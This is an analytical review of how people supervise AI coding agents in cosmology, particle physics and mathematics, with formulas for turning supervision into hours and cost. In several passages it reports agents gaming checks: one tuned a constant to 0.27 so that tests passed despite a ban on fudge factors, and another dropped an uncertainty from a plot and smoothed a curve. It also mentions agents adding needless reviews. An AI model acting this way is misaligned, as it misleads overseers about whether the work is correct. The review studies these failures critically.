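*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of a supervised project. Nguyen, a cosmologist, supervised Claude Code as it wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. The work took 57 sessions over 12 working days and produced about 2,100 lines of code. The tests used reference answers from CLASS-PT, an established program, which the new program matches to within about 1%.

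Nguyen documented 15 issues. The agent solved ten of them (67%) alone. Most of these were errors in copying formulas or conventions from CLASS-PT, and the tests made them easy to locate. Two more issues were solved faster because Nguyen noticed that a result's curve had the right shape but the wrong size. The other three needed human judgement.

But the agent spent 33 of the 57 sessions, or 58%, on a design that could not work. Sound waves in the early universe left a slightly preferred distance between galaxies, and later motions of matter blurred it. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also depends on the galaxy's own motion, so on their maps the blurring varies with direction:

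Σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²]σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)σ_BAO²

Here Σ² is the strength of the blurring, μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, f is the growth rate of cosmic structure, and σ_v² and σ_BAO² describe the motions. The strength is σ_v² across the line of sight (μ = 0) and (1 + f)²σ_v² along it (μ = 1). The agent's design relied on tables that are correct only if the blurring is the same in every direction. The agent kept adjusting the coefficients, and each change that improved one output made another worse. Errors in the six affected outputs ranged from 8% to 86%.

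Nguyen first tried a process prompt, suggesting that the design might be wrong and asking the agent to reconsider it. The agent defended the design and went back to adjusting coefficients. Nguyen then explained that the blurring depends on direction and proposed calculating results at a set of angles and combining them. The agent rebuilt the program in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

The agent had found the relevant part of CLASS-PT in its first sessions, so it had access to that code but lacked a reason to use it. On LabBench, by contrast, a hint with no biology in it had been enough. One failed prompt is weak evidence that only a physics idea would have worked, and Nguyen did not try pointing the agent to the other part of the code. Still, a log without the failed prompt would have omitted the most informative part of the episode.

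The figure of 33 sessions also depends partly on how long Nguyen was willing to wait before intervening. Nguyen estimates that a rule requiring human review after five to ten sessions without progress would have caught the problem around session 30 instead of session 56. The amount of work in a session also varies, and the dates of the issues suggest that these 33 took only about four days.

After the redesign, two of the program's nine outputs were still wrong by 1–2%. The agent multiplied a correction term by a constant, α, and tried values between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0.27 brought all nine errors below 1%. The agent saved the change, and every test passed. The project's written rules had banned "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula.

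Nguyen asked what α stood for in the theory, or whether it came from CLASS-PT. It came from neither. Setting α to zero pushed some errors above 1%, which showed that the constant was compensating for a fault elsewhere. One part of the calculation still used the same blurring in every direction. Correcting this took three lines of code, and all nine outputs then passed without a tuned constant. The agent had fitted α = 0.27 to one set of cosmological parameters, so the uncorrected program would have given wrong predictions for others.

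The correction came 50 minutes after the agent introduced the constant. A count of issues gives this one the same weight as a matrix stored in the wrong order, although rejecting the constant kept a hidden error out of software that other cosmologists may use.

**How firm the labels are.** A second pass classified the issues again from the development log, without seeing the original labels. The two passes agreed on the type of fault in all 15 cases and on the level of human help in 12. If the published labels are those of the first pass, the expected agreement by chance is 0.64, because both passes labelled most issues "autonomous". Kappa is then

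κ = (0.80 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.44

The passes disagreed on both issues that the published table lists as sped up by the physicist, so the line between "solved alone" and "sped up" is especially uncertain. The development log recorded each fix but not who proposed it, and the session transcripts no longer existed, so Nguyen had to rely on memory. The second pass was not done by an independent person.

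The published table also differs from the text, labelling 11 issues autonomous instead of ten. One of the 11 is the agent's introduction of the constant 0.27, which was a mistake, not a solution. A stricter count that Nguyen considers reasonable has 13 issues, nine of them solved by the agent alone. The share solved alone stays close to 70% under any of these counts, so relabelling a few issues matters much less than counting issues instead of sessions.

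Nguyen concludes that the supervision protocol, not the model's capability, was the main reason the software could be trusted. The study can't establish this because it didn't compare the results with those from another protocol or a stronger model. It does show that passing tests was not enough in this project, since a short question from an expert exposed a problem the tests had missed.

### Three particle-physics analyses

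Physicists have differed widely in how they supervise agents and in how they record that supervision. Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI*, directed Claude Code and Codex step by step to measure thrust in archived data from the ALEPH experiment. Thrust describes how closely the particles from an electron-positron collision line up along one axis. The agents wrote all the analysis code. The physicists reviewed each result, gave further instructions, and had to approve important choices such as which events to include and how to combine the uncertainties.

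Badea and colleagues list these sign-off points, the checks they made and the material they supplied, which included code from earlier ALEPH analyses. One check revealed too many particles in one direction, which they traced to a region of the detector. But their description of the supervision doesn't include the number of prompts or hours, so a reader can't tell how many corrections the agents needed.

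*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* presents JFC ("Just Furnish Context"), a framework that requires human approval at only one point. Agents plan the analysis, develop it on simulated data and try it on 10% of the real data in the region where the signal should appear. Other agents review their work. The system then stops until a person approves the analysis, requests changes or halts it. The agents can see the rest of the data only after approval. Physicists call revealing this data unblinding, and they delay it so that nobody can adjust the method to get a preferred answer.

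JFC logs the time of each decision at the approval step. The project's code history also separates the agents' working time before approval from waiting time and from the review and revision that followed. That last period includes work by the agents, so its length doesn't measure human time. The record also doesn't measure the effort physicists put into writing JFC's instructions, which cover how an analysis should proceed, which conventions to follow and what reviewers should check, so one approval doesn't mean that people helped only once.

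Recording what prompted a change is especially important after unblinding. In JFC's Higgs boson analysis, the first fit to the unblinded data gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then replaced an arbitrary assumption about the background with a measurement, and the result became 1.20 ± 1.13, closer to the expected value of 1. The change was scientifically sensible, and according to the paper, the agent found the problem itself. But readers need the log entry to check who found it, because people may also look for faults when they want the expected answer.

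*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* instead describes how the researchers and the agent divided the work. The agent inspected software, wrote code and proposed explanations for odd results. The researchers set the goal, authorized each large simulation, judged whether the agent's proposed checks made physical sense and decided what to claim. A table lists what each did at five stages of the work, but it covers "major intervention points rather than every interactive message". The researchers did not record their active time, so they made no claim about how much time the agent saved.

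| Project | Human role | Recorded | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALEPH thrust | Direction at every step | Inputs, sign-off points, checks | Number of prompts, hours |
| JFC | One approval before unblinding | Decisions with times, agents' working time | Human minutes, effort of writing the instructions |
| Monte Carlo study | Control of goals, production and claims | Roles at each stage | Individual messages, human minutes |

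These records can't show which way of supervising works best, because nobody ran the same analysis under two of them. Often they don't even include a simple record of time. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026) estimates that a study of stellar spectra took less than a week, but it does not separate the time people spent actively working from the time spent computing and waiting.

### Theory and mathematics

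In theoretical physics, a short message can take hours of expert work to write. Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, describes in *vibe physics* how he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the debris from electron-positron collisions. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. He had first asked several leading models to write the whole paper from one prompt, and they all failed.

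For the supervised attempt, he allowed himself only text prompts. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, though he could pass on calculations from other models. This rule works well for an intervention log because every piece of help appears in the transcript. Claude worked through a plan of 102 tasks and had a professional-looking draft within days.

The draft contained serious errors. Claude had dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. The central formula was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz told Claude which part was wrong and instructed it to derive that part from first principles. His message was two sentences long, but he needed hours to confirm that this part was the problem. Claude then fixed the formula and recalculated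 the results that depended on it.

Schwartz reports 270 sessions, 51,248 messages, 110 drafts and about 50 to 60 hours of human oversight. That many messages in 55 hours would be about 15 a minute, so he can't have written most of them. Message counts are therefore a poor measure of how often a human intervened. The hours are more useful, but the published total doesn't separate checking the physics from routine work such as moving labels on a plot.

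Mathematicians have tried to describe the human share in a more compact form. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), from Google DeepMind, gives each result a letter for autonomy and a number for importance:

| Autonomy | Importance |
|---|---|
| H: the core ideas are human, with minor help from AI | 0: negligible novelty |
| C: people and AI both contribute something essential | 1: new, but too minor for a research paper |
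| A: AI produces the core content with no essential human help | 2: publishable in a research journal |
| | 3: a major advance |
| | 4: a landmark breakthrough |

DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, calculated a set of constants in arithmetic geometry without help, and the researchers rate the resulting paper A2. They rate Aletheia's solution to one problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős A1. The letter rates autonomy and the number rates importance. Separate scales are useful because a result can be fully autonomous and still unimportant.

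People can disagree about which letter a paper should get. For a paper on decision-making algorithms, Aletheia found a better bound than any of the human attempts. The researchers still rate the paper H because they judged that the AI's part was minor and that the human authors could have supplied it. A mathematician who considers that bound essential might choose C.

DeepMind's human-AI interaction cards give more detail by listing the main exchanges in order, with a link to the original prompts and outputs. One card covers a paper that grew out of the Erdős problem. A person posed the problem and Aletheia solved it. The mathematicians proved a more general version and asked for another interesting generalization. A second system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, proposed one without a full proof. The mathematicians then extended the theorem further and proved the extended version.

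The cards make clear who contributed which idea, but they omit the time spent and some unsuccessful attempts. For another paper, the mathematicians gave the same question to several models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. The card lists only that answer. Recognizing it as useful took expertise, so the log should also include the rejected answers.

### Biases in case studies

The interventions in even a complete log depend on when the supervisor chose to check the agent's work. Nguyen usually stepped in after several sessions without progress, and saw no case where the supervisor's intuition was wrong or less efficient than the agent's approach. Nguyen attributes this to selection, because a supervisor who intervenes only when an agent is stuck has few chances to interrupt good work. Such a supervisor may also miss an agent that is making steady progress towards a wrong answer.

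Supervisors sometimes make mistakes. In *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), a case study of chip-design software, one human suggestion led the agents to a useful method, but a later one did not improve the results. In one project, people used four of 16 selected interventions to cut back needless reviews or procedures that the agents or their harness had added.

An evaluator can test whether an intervention helped by saving the agent's state just before the intervention and running two copies, one with the input and one without. Several pairs are better because runs vary by chance. The evaluator can also have the supervisor, at randomly chosen moments, write down what they would say without sending it. If the agent often solves the problem anyway, it needed less help than the log records.

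Counts of human interventions usually leave out help written before the run. Nguyen's agent started with tests, a shared record of earlier attempts and a list of rules. The agent in the neural-network project had a human-written brief with suggested directions and a template for its working loop. Fei and colleagues turned their technical corrections into reusable instructions, and the same problems did not come back. This is good practice, but it moves human help from the log into the harness. In a second project, Fei and colleagues would log fewer interventions even if the model had not improved. A fair record therefore lists every instruction file, who wrote it and how long it took to write, separately from help given during the run.

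Failed projects are the hardest to account for, because most are never published. Schwartz writes that he now works on several ambitious problems at once, "most of which fail". Suppose a group starts ten projects. Three succeed after five interventions each, and the group abandons the other seven after 20 each. The published logs average five interventions per project, but the group made 155 interventions in total, or about 52 per success.

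DeepMind's work on the Erdős problems is unusual because it reports the failures. In December 2025, the researchers gave Aletheia 700 problems that a public database listed as open, and it returned 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that mathematicians could mark as right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant. Nine of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left four new results, two of them partial.

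The researchers rate the four new results A0 or A1. These ratings fairly describe where the mathematics came from, but they leave out the work of the team of mathematicians who sorted through 212 answers to find the results. A reader who saw only the ratings would think the agent had needed almost no help. To measure supervision, a group would have to register each project when it starts and publish the log even if the project fails.

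## Converting supervision into hours and cost

A complete log shows how many minutes people spent helping an agent. To find out whether the agent saved time, a research group has to compare those minutes, including any spent on failed attempts, with the time the same work takes without the agent.

### The expected-time formula

Suppose a researcher needs H hours to do a task alone. If the researcher gives it to an agent first, checking the result takes r hours, and the result is acceptable with probability p. If it isn't acceptable, the researcher does the whole task by hand. The average time is then

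T = r + (1 − p)H

and the saving is pH − r. The agent's running time doesn't count as long as the researcher can do something else meanwhile.

For a three-hour task with half an hour of checking and a 46% chance of an acceptable result, the expected human time T is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours, a saving of 29%. If checking takes 1.38 hours, there is no saving. The 46% is a completion rate that OpenAI reports for its own researchers' tasks. The task length and checking time are assumptions, so the 29% is not an estimate of what OpenAI saves.

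The average combines two outcomes. The researcher finishes in half an hour in 46% of cases but takes 3.5 hours in the other 54%, which is longer than without the agent. Using the agent therefore slows down most tasks, even though it reduces the total time.

*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* proposes a related measure, the number of validated tasks completed per researcher-hour. In the example, it rises 42%, from 0.33 to 0.47, which is equivalent to a 29% cut in time per task.

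### Setup, retries and missed flaws

The simple formula leaves out several terms. One is setup time, s, spent writing the task description and collecting the files, which adds directly to T. A group that runs the same kind of analysis every week can spread most of this time over many tasks, but a group with a one-off problem can't.

Checking also takes less time when failures are easy to spot. Suppose a good result takes 45 minutes to check. If a bad one takes five minutes to reject, the average check takes 23 minutes and the agent saves about an hour per task. If a bad one also takes 45 minutes, the saving falls to 38 minutes.

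After a failure, the researcher can run the agent again instead of taking over. A second attempt takes another r hours to check, so it saves time on average only if its chance of success is above r/H, which is 17% in the example. If attempts were independent, that chance would still be 46%, but they usually aren't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours: it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent in the example follows this pattern and succeeds 38% of the time on the mixed third, its average is still 46%. But after one failure, a second attempt has only a 15% chance of success, so retrying takes slightly more time on average than it saves.

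Guiding the agent can work better than simply retrying. Suppose guidance takes g hours, including the second check, and leads the agent to succeed with probability h. If starting again by hand takes H hours, guiding the agent first takes less time on average whenever g is less than hH. A pointer or a scientific idea may easily meet this condition if the supervisor can see what went wrong.

The checker may also miss flaws. Let m be the chance of accepting a bad result, and L the hours that the mistake eventually costs. Then

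T = r + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mL]

If the checker misses one flaw in ten, the time recorded for the task falls from 2.12 to 1.96 hours, because the checker accepts some results that needed redoing. But about 10% of the accepted results are then wrong, and if each takes more than about 19 hours to correct, the agent saves nothing. People make mistakes in their own work too, so a fair comparison should include the time needed to correct those.

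The table changes one thing at a time in the original example. The guidance row assumes 45 minutes of help that works 60% of the time.

| Case | Average hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 3.00 | None |
| Agent first, half-hour check | 2.12 | 29% |
| With 15 minutes of setup | 2.37 | 21% |
| One retry, attempts independent | 1.64 | 45% |
| One retry, GPT-5's pattern | 2.15 | 28% |
| Guidance after a failure | 1.55 | 48% |
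| Checker misses 10% of flaws | 1.96, plus later costs | 35% before later costs |

To convert hours into money, multiply the saving by the cost of an hour of the researcher's time, w, and subtract the cost of running the agent, c:

saving in money = w(pH − r) − c

At $100 an hour and $20 a run, the example saves $68. The second term can be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026), writing for TechRadar, gives a later figure of up to $23,000 a day. At $100 an hour, $600 pays for six hours of a researcher's time. But much of that spending probably goes on work nobody would have done by hand, and the formula leaves out the value of that extra work.

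### OpenAI's completion rates

The 46% comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which tracks how often coding agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists these rates of completion without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
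|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents are less reliable on the longer tasks, but each success saves more time. For a six-hour task with a 35% success rate, the researcher can spend up to 2.1 hours checking before the saving disappears, compared with 1.38 hours for the three-hour task.

The kind of work makes a bigger difference. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. For a three-hour task with a half-hour check, those rates would give savings of 62% and 8%. A laboratory that applied one average rate to all its work would delegate too little of the monitoring and too much of the coding.

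In its September post, OpenAI reports success from January to July on tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate, so the tasks are not a random sample of research. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. The time a person would need was estimated, and the November time bands are also based on estimated effort. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its trend chart omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

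If the November figures use the same method, the main reason for caution is that they exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If a fifth of the tasks had uncertain outcomes and all of those were failures, the 46% would become 37%. The tasks that a classifier can't judge may also take a person longest to check. The trend is harder to interpret too, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, or learn to pick tasks that suit the agents. Still, neither change seems likely to account for a doubling in seven months.

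An unaided completion rate also leaves out tasks the agent completed with help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. A researcher willing to guide the agent will therefore finish more of these tasks with it than the unaided rate suggests, but the rate doesn't measure how long the guidance takes.

The value of p also depends on the standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. An agent that never meets the standard adds r hours to every task, unless repairing its drafts takes less time than doing the work from scratch.

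### Time horizons

METR's time horizon seems to offer a shortcut, since it describes an agent's ability in hours of human work. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

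P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h/4^(1/b).

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since then. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task doubles about every 3.6 months.

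These values depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR considered measurements above 16 hours on the new set unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but the times humans need to complete them are estimates.

Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

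METR's results don't measure how much supervision an agent needs, because the agents work with no human input and a program scores their results. A week of work on a formal proof may need almost no human checking because a proof checker can verify it, while a week of data analysis may need a day of checking if a wrong background model gives a plausible answer.

Real research also lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon of slightly under three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that at 80% reliability, METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon, and the figures imply an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

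The comparison doesn't support the claim in Naam's title that METR's charts are wrong. Naam extrapolated the METR-style values from a general index of AI ability, and some of the tasks that researchers hand over may be unclear or impossible. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work. OpenAI's rates are still the better guide to how much to delegate, because they come from real requests by researchers.

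The gap is widest where the work depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none useful. Since p is zero here, the time spent reading the proposals adds to the total.

### The checks scientists would keep

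Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, from November 2026, shows why many scientists would resist checking agents less, even if agents become more reliable. Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences about what they would need to trust an agent with their own studies. Several already compare AI answers with the original publications instead of relying on the summaries. They worried about confident answers with subtle errors, and about tools that retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

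Ai2 also says researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened. These checks take very different amounts of time. A harness can log file access, so a person can review it in a minute. Comparing a claim with the cited paper takes longer, but a researcher can limit this to the claims that matter most. Finding a paper that the agent overlooked may mean repeating much of the search, which brings r closer to H. Delegating a literature review can therefore save less time than delegating a data analysis, even when the agent's success rate is the same.

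Five dimensions of trust emerged from the interviews: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Only some of these concern whether the answer is right. If an agent analysed medical records correctly but also opened patient files it had no permission to read, the result would pass a check of the numbers but still be unusable.

The formula doesn't account for skills that a researcher fails to develop because an agent does the work. One early-career biologist deliberately limits AI use while learning skills to teach future students. Delegating that work would save the biologist hours now but might make them slower at spotting errors later. The 17 interviewees came from Ai2's existing network and are not a representative sample, so the interviews can't show how common such views are, but they identify checks that an evaluator should include when timing r.

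### Measuring supervision in a trial

The direct way to measure supervision is to assign tasks at random to an expert alone, an agent alone, or an expert with the agent. The evaluator records how many minutes people actively work under each arrangement, and graders score every result without knowing which arrangement produced it.

The expert-alone group gives H, the time an expert needs for the task, and the rate of human error. The agent-alone group gives p, the agent's success rate, and timing reviewers on its output gives r, the review time. The third group, experts working with the agent, gives the actual time, including interventions. If that time is well below r + (1 − p)H, the experts are probably repairing the agent's failed attempts instead of starting again. If it is above, they may be spending too long on runs that can't be saved.

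For planning, the evaluator should compare average times. The median would be misleading in the worked example because it rises from 3 to 3.5 hours even though the total time falls. To detect the example's 53-minute saving with 80% power, the trial would need about 58 tasks in each of the two groups with experts, or roughly 300 hours of expert time. This assumes that the time an expert needs when working alone has a standard deviation of 1.5 hours.

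Existing experiments cover parts of this design. METR compared agents working alone with 61 machine-learning experts working alone under equivalent conditions. The experts made 71 attempts. The agents did better with two hours per attempt, and the experts did better with eight. The models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, but the reversal shows that a trial with a single time limit can mislead. In their replication experiment, Nadgir and colleagues timed people working with and without an agent but did not score the quality of the work.

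For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because all participants worked with AI, this measures the gain from a newer model, not from having an agent at all. A script's running time is easy to measure, so the task probably needed less checking than most research.

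A trial has to time people because their own estimates can be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The error in the developers' estimates is more likely to carry over, since someone who remembers the half-hour successes better than the 3.5-hour failures would also overestimate the time saved.

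In METR's follow-up in early 2026, many developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. AI may have saved the most time on these tasks, so results from the remaining ones could understate its benefit. An evaluator can avoid this by supplying the tasks, as METR did in its fixed-task pilot, but participants then lack the familiarity with a project that helps researchers notice when a result looks wrong.
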